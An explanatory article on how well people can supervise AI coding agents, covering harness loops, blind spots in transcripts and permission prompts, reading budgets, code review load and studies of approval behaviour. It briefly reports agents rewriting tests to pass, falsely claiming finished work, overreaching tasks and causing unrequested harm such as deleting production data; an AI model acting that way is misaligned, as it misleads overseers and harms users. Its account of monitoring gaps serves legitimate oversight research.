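# Human oversight of AI coding agents: how much of their activity a supervisor can monitor

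## What does a coding agent do, and what can its supervisor see?

An AI coding agent does software work by choosing and running actions on a computer, such as reading and editing files, running commands and contacting outside services. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. An agent changes the machine directly, whereas older coding assistants offered text that a developer could accept or ignore. Anthropic defines this workflow as one in which the AI acts "while you watch, redirect, or step away".

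The supervisor, who remains answerable for that work, may be the developer who typed the request or a team that oversees many agents at once. What the supervisor can know depends on the traces the agent's work leaves, and the way the agent operates determines where those traces appear.

### The working loop

A language model only produces text, so a separate program, called the harness, has to run its actions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness provides the model's tools and manages the model's input.

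The loop begins when the harness sends the model the developer's request, along with standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request to act, such as running a given command in a given folder. The harness checks whether the call is allowed and, if so, runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for the next step. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, and that last reply is the message the developer reads. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source and test files, edits the source, then reruns the tests and reports that all three pass.

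Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's product, on which he works. He notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the developer. He also points out that the closing message is often not the main output, which is the code the agent has written or edited on the machine. (The two companies count differently: a "turn" at Anthropic is one round trip between model and tools, while at OpenAI it is everything between a request and the final reply.)

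A person can intervene at the check before each tool call. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. If the developer refuses, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. But in recent versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in auto mode, where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) blocks risky actions instead of asking the developer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, and the classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. The harness asks a person only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session. A developer who installs the product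 today and keeps the default settings should therefore expect few permission prompts.

### One request, five views

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "fix the failing test". The run described here combines Anthropic's walk-through with a scenario that *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) uses to explain why records of agents' activity are hard to piece together.

The main agent hands the diagnosis to a subagent, a second agent that it starts for part of the task. The subagent calls the shell tool with `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. The shell starts Node, which runs JavaScript, and Node starts further processes for the test files. One of these processes reads the source code, writes a results file and connects to a remote server for sample data. The subagent then reports briefly that the login code in `auth.ts` treats expired sessions as valid. The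 main agent edits that file, reruns the test and reports success.

The developer has up to five views of this run. The live screen is whatever the harness displays while the agent works. A permission prompt presents one proposed action and waits for an answer. The diff lists the lines of code added and removed. The session transcript is the harness's stored record of messages, tool calls and results, which Claude Code writes to a plain text file on the developer's machine. The operating-system record lists the processes, files and network connections that the machine handles, and somebody has to set up a program outside the harness to collect it.

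| Event | Live screen | Permission prompt | Diff | Session transcript | Operating-system record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent starts the subagent | One row with a name and short task | Usually none | Nothing | The call and, later, the subagent's final message | Possibly nothing distinct |
| Subagent runs `npm test` | Detail only in the subagent's own view | Names the subagent; none in auto mode or if a rule allows the command | Nothing | Command and printed output, in the subagent's transcript | A shell process |
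| Node starts test processes | Printed output at most | None | Nothing | Printed output at most | Each process and its parent |
| A test process writes a results file | Printed output at most | None | The file, if version control tracks it | Printed output at most | The write, if the recorder covers files |
| A test process contacts the server | Printed output at most | None | Nothing | Printed output at most | The process and the address |
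| Main agent edits `auth.ts` | The edit | Asks in manual mode | The changed lines | The call and its result | A file write by the harness |

Once the shell has started Node, the harness only waits for the command to finish and stores its output, so the transcript records the connection to the server only if the test prints a line about it. Wong and Chen describe this as a gap between what an agent integration reported and the activity observed on the machine. An operating-system record of the connection is also incomplete, because it doesn't identify the agent or the tool call behind it.

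A permission prompt has a related weakness. A supervisor who approves `npm test` in effect approves every process, file write and connection that the tests involve, but the prompt doesn't list them. Anthropic also gives `npm test` as an example of a trusted command that developers may want to allow in advance. If they do, no prompt appears, even in manual mode.

Subagents further reduce what the supervisor sees live. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends them for test runs because they keep the long output out of the main conversation, and Anthropic explains elsewhere that only a subagent's final message returns to its parent. This is meant to save space in the model's limited working context, but it also means the supervisor's main view shows less. Subagents run in the background by default, and when one finishes successfully, the harness immediately removes its row from the panel.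 The supervisor can still open its transcript from the task list for the next thirty seconds.

Other details appear only when the developer presses a key or clicks. Anthropic describes tool results that stay collapsed until the developer clicks on them. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, calls to an outside service appear by default as a single line, such as "Called slack 3 times" for a workplace chat program. According to the current edition, a command that reaches its time limit normally moves to the background and keeps running, with its output going to a file. Developers can get any of this detail, but they have to suspect that there is something to look for.

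The diff is the most familiar of the five views, since programmers have long used it to review each other's work. It clearly shows the edit to `auth.ts`, but not anything the tests did to a remote system. The undo function is similarly limited. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but these checkpoints cannot reverse changes to databases, online services or deployed software.

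### How developers use these views

There is still little evidence on what supervisors do with this information. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used agents daily. The three researchers work at Microsoft, which sells coding agents, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company. The researchers identified four forms of oversight.

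**Control set in advance** covers the settings and standing instructions that developers write before they delegate work. One participant kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another had barely changed the default configuration, and a third used an agent that a different team had set up, without choosing the model behind it. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a project file, because the harness summarises long conversations and can lose early instructions.

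In **joint planning**, developers draft a plan with the agent before it starts work, discuss the design and split the job into pieces small enough to test separately. Some write the central lines of code themselves when the plan repeatedly fails to match what they want. Developers plan this way partly to reduce later checking.

Participants rarely monitored the agent in real time. Most never set out to read its reasoning as it worked, and those who looked mostly skimmed. They relied instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took abnormally long. One developer who intervened found that the redirected agent did not get back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

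Participants discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. They read diffs, ran tests and sometimes asked another model to judge the result. They reviewed more thoroughly when the stakes were higher. One developer approved every line of code bound for a larger system, while another was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Corrections took a lot of work because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others, and the developer then has to review everything again.

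To keep this review manageable, participants used shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair, but some are riskier than others. In the running example, a passing test is weak evidence on its own because an agent can rewrite a test to make it pass, though anyone who read the diff would see the change.

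The researchers acknowledge that the four-part division partly reflects their interview questions, which asked about work before, during and after a run. They also suggest that live monitoring was lacking because participants delegated small tasks that finished quickly, leaving little to watch. The study therefore cannot show how people supervise a run of several hundred tool calls. It does indicate that experienced users, given a choice, concentrate on the work before and after the run and largely ignore the live screen.

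### Recorded, looked at, recognised

The word "monitored" conflates three questions: whether any record captured the action, whether anyone looked at that record, and whether the person looking would have recognised a problem.

Each can fail on its own. If the developer has only the session transcript, the connection to the remote server may fail the first test, because nothing recorded it. If `npm test` had also printed a warning that it had emptied a shared database, the warning would be in the subagent's transcript. But the developer would probably never open that transcript if the subagent's summary mentioned only the login code. The diff records the edit to `auth.ts`, and the developer very likely reads it, but whether reading it helps depends on what the developer knows. One interviewee had released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line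 and thought the code "looked legit".

A supervisor who relies on records catches a bad action only if the records capture it, someone looks at the record, and that person recognises the action as bad. The share caught is therefore the product of the shares that pass each step. In a hypothetical case where the records capture 80% of bad actions, someone looks at half of those, and the reader recognises half of what they look at, the supervisor catches 20% of all bad actions. Recording every bad action would raise this only to 25%.

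A permission prompt shows a person the action before it runs, but it does not guarantee that they pay attention. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and we cannot tell from this rate alone how carefully they read them.

### One agent or thousands

The answers also depend on who is supervising. A developer running one agent knows the request and the project, and can stop the run with a single key. Anthropic offers a screen for following many independent sessions, which extends this kind of supervision somewhat beyond one agent. An organisation with thousands of agents can impose settings on every installation and keep records, but its security staff did not write the requests and will open only a fraction of the sessions. They may not even have the session transcripts, which Claude Code stores on each developer's machine unless the organisation arranges to collect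 them.

In the running example, the developer who wrote the tests would know at once whether the server's address is the usual source of sample data, but probably has no record of the connection. The security team may well have that record but cannot easily tell whether the address is expected.

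## How much of an agent's work can one person follow?

A supervisor with perfect records would still run out of time to read them, and a simple budget shows how soon. The share of agents' actions that one person can follow is at most:

minutes available ÷ (agents × actions per agent × minutes to understand one action)

The share of agents' work a developer can follow is the time available for review divided by the time needed to read every action, with both measured over the same period. Suppose a developer runs four agents, each agent takes 60 actions an hour, and understanding one action takes 30 seconds. Reading everything would take 120 minutes for every hour of work, so a developer who can spare 15 minutes an hour could follow at most an eighth of it. The actual share would be lower, because this estimate leaves out the time it takes to find the right record and to return to other work.

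### Putting measured values into the budget

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published data from 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions that 43 developers ran in their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026. The agents made 432,510 tool calls in 2,783 hours of work on requests, or about 155 calls per working hour. If time spent waiting for the developer is included, with each idle gap capped at one hour, the rate falls to about 56 calls per hour.

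| Case | Agents | Actions per agent per hour | Time per action | Reading needed per hour | Share covered in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed values | 4 | 60 | 30 seconds | 120 minutes | 13% |
| Sessions open, with idle gaps | 4 | 56 | 30 seconds | 112 minutes | 13% |
| Agents working without a break | 4 | 155 | 30 seconds | 310 minutes | 5% |
| The same, with quicker reading | 4 | 155 | 5 seconds | 52 minutes | 29% |
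| One agent working without a break | 1 | 155 | 30 seconds | 78 minutes | 19% |

The assumed rate of 60 actions an hour therefore suits a developer who goes back and forth with the agents. An agent that works without a break takes an action every 23 seconds on average. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to read each action could not keep up with one such agent, even working full time. With four agents, the supervisor would have less than six seconds per action.

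Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people take to understand an action, so the 30 seconds is an assumption, and the true figure must vary widely. Nearly a quarter of the Codex calls they timed used a tool that mostly waits for a command to finish, and a reader can skip those almost immediately. A long shell command may take minutes to understand and, like `npm test`, can start activity that the tool call doesn't list. Even at five seconds per action, a person supervising four busy agents still covers less than a third of the work in 15 minutes.

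The hourly rates are also averages, and a few long runs account for much of them. In the same data, the median request led to two tool calls, which a developer can easily read in full, and took 38 seconds. One request in ten led to at least 30 calls, and one in a hundred led to at least 113, which would take almost an hour to read at 30 seconds each. The budget matters mainly for those long runs and for developers who run several agents at once.

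Other data sets show a similar amount of work per instruction. Zhu and colleagues found an average of 10.8 tool calls per request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. *TraceDance* (2026) reports averages of 52.4 tool calls and 5.8 user-written messages per Claude Code session, or about nine calls per message. Users who know more about the task are better placed to judge the agent's work, but they also have more of it to check. Anthropic found that novices' prompts led to about five actions and 600 words of output each, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts' prompts.

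Developers do not appear to spend enough time to read everything an agent does. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the median wait before a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, which had to cover reading, thinking and typing. At 30 seconds per action, a developer could read fewer than three actions in that time. The comparison is rough, since developers can also read while the agent works. Longer waits do not necessarily mean more careful reading. One in ten waits lasted over 20 minutes, and some of these developers had probably gone to do something else.

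Better tools can reduce the time it takes to supervise each agent. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), researchers interviewed 14 developers about running several agents at once, then tested a supervision interface with 16 participants. With the interface, participants completed more tasks, ran more agents at the same time and spent less effort tracking them. But the researchers found no improvement in participants' control over the agents, and some participants felt less familiar with the code when the tool did the tracking for them. If developers use the time they save to start more agents, the share of the work they understand may not rise.

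### More automatic approval, more interruptions

The budget sets only an upper limit, so how people actually use their attention is a separate question. The most cited evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied the use of the company's own product, Claude Code. The study defines a "turn" as the time from when the agent starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted.

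Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest have become much longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Anthropic also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

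Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it runs and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The interruption figures are evidence against the simplest worry, that people turn on automatic approval and stop paying attention. If all experienced users had done that, they would interrupt less often.

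But the figures are weaker evidence that developers now direct their attention better. A developer who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing one, whereas a developer who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt. Some of the increase may therefore be interruptions replacing refusals. Turns with more actions also give developers more chances to interrupt, so the rate per turn can rise while the rate per action stays flat or falls. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards manual approval.

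The most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). None of the common reasons that Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a dangerous action. An interruption rate alone cannot show that supervisors paid attention at the right moments. To show that, a study would have to count the turns that deserved an interruption and report how many of them got one.

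Two further results from the study fit the reading budget. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. And in a sample of tool calls by customers' agents, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. (It used a model to classify these calls, and because the model sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, both percentages are upper bounds.)

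Newer figures come from researchers outside the company. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to log their work in public code repositories. They compared their Claude Code sessions directly with Anthropic's results:

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | SWE-chat, data to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
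| 99.9th-percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupt | About 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 4.5% |

The interruption rate in SWE-chat was stable over time. Its developers are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, so the gap between the two studies may reflect different users. Anthropic reported that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with the agent asking in only about 3% of turns. Supervisors should therefore be cautious about relying on the agent to signal when it needs attention.

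Baumann and colleagues also found that users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A language model labelled these objections, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones. There were about ten objections after a turn for every interruption during one. This matches the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose participants concentrated on finished work. Objecting afterwards works well for code, which the agent can rewrite, but is of little use once an action has deleted data or sent it elsewhere.

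### Code review as a second load

Reviewing the finished code gives supervisors another chance to catch problems they missed during the run, if those problems appear in the diff. Most teams do this through a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the shared code, but those colleagues also have limited time to read.

Advice to read code slowly is much older than coding agents. Michael Fagan developed formal inspections at IBM in the 1970s, in which a small group worked through code together at a planned pace. In 2006, SmartBear, which sells review software, studied reviews at Cisco and then recommended reading no more than about 500 lines an hour. Everyday reviews had become lighter well before agents arrived. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) describes contemporary review as brief discussion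 among few reviewers, with quick approval.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how review changed as output grew at a mid-sized software firm, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

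The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If the median is a fair guide, each reviewer faced about three and a half times as many lines as before. At 500 lines an hour, the median change would take about seven minutes to read instead of four.

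The firm did not find that much extra time for reading. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without any comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. These figures are consistent with people having a fairly fixed amount of time for careful review and clicking "approve" on everything else, although a reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

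AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others from the same author in the same month, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Review seems to have become sparser across all the firm's code because there was so much more of it. Evidence is mixed on whether each AI-written change takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code, but He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds.

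The firm's code did not clearly get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The firm was unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending for coding tools, so other companies may see smaller increases in output and less pressure on reviewers.

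Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on code in the SWE-chat data before and after each commit (a saved set of changes). The scanner found 0.47 new problems per 1,000 lines where an agent had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Users also kept 65% of the agent's lines in sessions where agents wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% in sessions where both contributed. The researchers note that this difference could mean either better output or less scrutiny. The higher rate of security problems makes it hard to assume that the output was better.

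Open-source projects provide broader evidence. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests, and only AI reviewers had looked at most of the rest. People helped review about 16% of all the pull requests.

Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects, and found that people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. The low overall figure therefore depends a lot on which projects use agents, and many human-written changes go unreviewed too. However, about 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. GitHub may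 also not have recorded every review, since the developer who started the agent could have read the code before submitting it. The study shows how seldom a person left a comment, which is only a rough guide to how much agent-written code gets merged unread.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) used a stricter count for open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, including only formal reviews by a human other than the author. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had such a review throughout the period. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. The clearest drop was among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, to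 below 30%. Part of the difference between this group and other contributors therefore predates the agents, but the fall is what one would expect when one person's output grows faster than colleagues can read it.

Many reviewers now use AI to work through the changes awaiting review. Among developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Reviewers need less time per change as a result, but their understanding of the code depends partly on a second model's description of it.

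### What supervisors say about the load

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who supervise coding agents. They ran the survey in August and September 2026, recruiting 124 respondents through social media posts and referrals and 79 through Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants. Half used coding agents every day, and the median respondent had used them for a year. Claude Code was the most common product, and almost two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States.

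The researchers discarded most of the 583 submissions they received. They removed submissions that were incomplete or duplicate, those that failed attention checks, and a few from respondents who identified themselves as bots. They then excluded 251 more because the respondents had taken less than 13 minutes to finish a survey designed for 20 to 30. This screening makes the remaining answers more credible but may have removed some genuine respondents who worked fast. The sample is not representative of developers in general, and the answers describe what people believe they do.

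Most respondents (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the volume of code agents produced. When asked about specific difficulties, 55% named large changes or changes across several files, and 51% named spotting problems in code that looks plausible. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Respondents who reviewed code carefully were often less careful when approving an agent's individual actions.

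The researchers then asked how mentally demanding various supervision activities were. Three stood out, with more than half of respondents rating each as very or extremely demanding:

- reading and making sense of code that was not their own (59%)
- keeping track of changes spread over several files, sessions or agents (58%)
- coping with doubt about whether the output was right and nothing was missing (57%).

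The first of these is an old problem. As Wu and colleagues note, Bacchelli and Bird found in 2013 that code reviewers struggled most with understanding a change, when its author was a colleague who could explain it. The second is more closely tied to agents, and the reading budget doesn't include it. Supervising four agents on one project may take more than four times the work of supervising one, because the supervisor also has to work out how their changes affect each other.

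Yet 83% of respondents in the same survey said agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents said this and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Agents can save a developer hours of typing but still leave difficult checking to do in one concentrated block.

The survey also found that 57% of respondents watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. This seems to conflict with the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose participants rarely monitored agents in real time. The interviews took place a year earlier and involved short tasks, which may explain part of the difference. "Watching" can also mean anything from reading each command to occasionally glancing at the screen. Respondents' reasons for intervening suggest that they mostly looked for wasted or misdirected work. The most common reason was that the agent had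 misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

### Vigilance and complacency

In the reading budget, a supervisor's fifteenth minute of reading counts as much as the first. Psychologists who study how people work with machines have long known that this is too optimistic, and two of their findings apply here.

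The first is the vigilance decrement, which means that people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it during and after the Second World War because radar operators were missing signals on their screens. In the experiment he published in 1948, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face and had to respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour, although the task had not become harder.

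The second is automation complacency, in which people check a machine less closely because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in 1993 with a simulated flight task. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system occasionally missed a fault, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. They caught far fewer of these missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring the system was their only job, the problem largely disappeared.

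The vigilance decrement probably has little effect on a developer who runs one agent on short tasks. The median turn lasts well under a minute, so the developer alternates between typing, reading and testing rather than watching a clock face for two hours. The decrement is a greater concern for someone who tries to watch one of the rare runs that last most of an hour, and for security staff who monitor a stream of alerts from many agents. Their task may even be harder than the laboratory one, because a harmful command can look ordinary to a person who is paying full attention, while anyone looking at the pointer could see a double jump.

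Complacency seems likely to carry over better because the conditions are so similar. Developers start an agent so that they can do something else, and the agent's actions are nearly always harmless. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, respondents who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were somewhat more likely to say that they approved code they did not fully understand, which hints at the same pattern. The correlation was weak (0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and it cannot show which came first.

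Coding agents make ordinary mistakes all the time, and 41% of respondents said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. These failures should keep developers suspicious of the code, but they provide almost no practice in spotting the much rarer actions that damage a system or expose data. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of automation" (1983) that the less often a system fails, the less practised people become at catching the failures that remain. A developer who finds a bug in every second pull request may never have seen an agent delete the wrong database, and may not recognise the command that does it.

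## Do people catch a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

With a permission prompt, the supervisor doesn't have to search a long transcript for an action, but still has to recognise the danger. In one experiment from August 2026, people stopped about 14% of dangerous commands. In another from the same month, they stopped about 60% of actions that went beyond the task.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

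Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the larger experiment and announces a product change that the results support. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

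Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89.0%). According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. The rest of the table follows from these counts:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
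|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the person would have stopped 943 commands in 1,053 sessions, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The person would have had to answer every prompt to stop six more commands, and 110 would still have run.

A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers did worse on the commands that the classifier let through. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently also harder for people to recognise as dangerous. This calculation applies to people as inattentive as these testers. Someone who saw only a few carefully selected prompts might add more protection.

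Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. An agent that asked permission for every tool call would reach 50 prompts in about 20 minutes at the rate Zhu and colleagues measured, which was 155 calls per working hour. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the refusal rates compare different people rather than the same people over time. Some of the decline may reflect which testers got that far, since people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

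Anthropic sells the product it tested, which is more reason to doubt the classifier's score than the testers'. If the planted commands resembled the actions the classifier was built to block, its 89% would be higher than its score on other dangers. That resemblance would not raise the testers' 13.6% in the same way. Their score depends more on how well they understood the commands, because a tester who doesn't know what a command does has little reason to refuse it. Anthropic's post gives little information about that. It calls them "professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption, and it describes the commands only as clearly dangerous.

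Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. The same announcement claimed that auto mode had stopped every attack in a test of malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other content, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation of this.

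### How people answer prompts in everyday use

Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether people catch dangerous actions, because if one prompt in a thousand proposed something harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because auto mode became available in March and the users who still answer prompts by hand may differ from those who did before.

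Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which shows that they don't simply agree to whatever it proposes. But a plan can be wrong in many ordinary ways, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better one, so we would expect even people who read every command carefully to reject plans more often than commands.

Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are broad enough to remove almost all of the check. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much in practice. About 62% of users had bypassed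 permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that still appear. A user who has allowed every Python program in advance is never asked to approve a harmful one, and the rate does not count its execution.

Anthropic also studied harm in real projects, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data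 a service depends on.

Unlike the controlled study, these sessions involved people with something to lose. But the users chose their own settings, so those who approved actions manually may have worked on different or riskier tasks. Rules written in advance may also have let some harmful actions through without a prompt. Because the sample includes only flagged sessions, the percentages do not measure how often ordinary sessions cause harm.

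### When people refused more than half

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated personal assistant. Over a scripted day, the assistant sorted their inbox, helped them get to the airport and finished their travel plans. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions it proposed. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the tasks called for.

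Yan divided the participants into three groups. In the per-action group, 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. In the screened group, 44 people decided on ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, after a model had let the other eight through. In the rules group, 35 people first decided how the assistant should handle four kinds of action, such as spending money, and then answered prompts only when their rules required it.

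The table gives the share of prompts for each overreach action that participants approved:

| Overreach action | Per-action group | Screened group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
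| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All overreach prompts | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The per-action group approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions and stopped the rest, while still allowing about 94% of the required actions. Overall, they approved roughly 73% of prompts, compared with 97% among Claude Code users.

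Some of the approvals in Yan's study were probably reasonable, because Yan counted any action the task did not require as overreach, even if the participant might welcome it. Many travellers would be glad if an assistant called the airport to confirm their flight, and 30 of the 34 people in the per-action group allowed it. Excluding that call, the group approved only about a third of the overreach. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of commands that presumably no developer would want to run. The two groups therefore differed more in clear mistakes than in the headline figures.

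### Why the results are so far apart

The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's per-action group |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions | One per session | 7 of 18 prompts |
| Earlier prompts | Sometimes 50 or more | At most 17 |
| Participants' job | Coding work | Deciding on each action |
| Preparation | Not told what the study measured | Asked beforehand about similar actions |
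| What the prompt described | A dangerous command | An everyday action in plain language |
| Real loss from a wrong approval | None | None |
| Unwanted actions stopped | 13.6% | 59.7% |

A common objection to Anthropic's result is that the testers were paid to take part and risked nothing of their own, whereas a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. This is a fair reason not to apply the 13.6% directly to real projects, but it doesn't explain the gap between the experiments, because Yan's participants had nothing to lose either. They received $10 for a simulation that had no access to their real accounts, and still refused most of the overreach. However, the planted purchases and private messages may have felt more personal than a command in someone else's test project.

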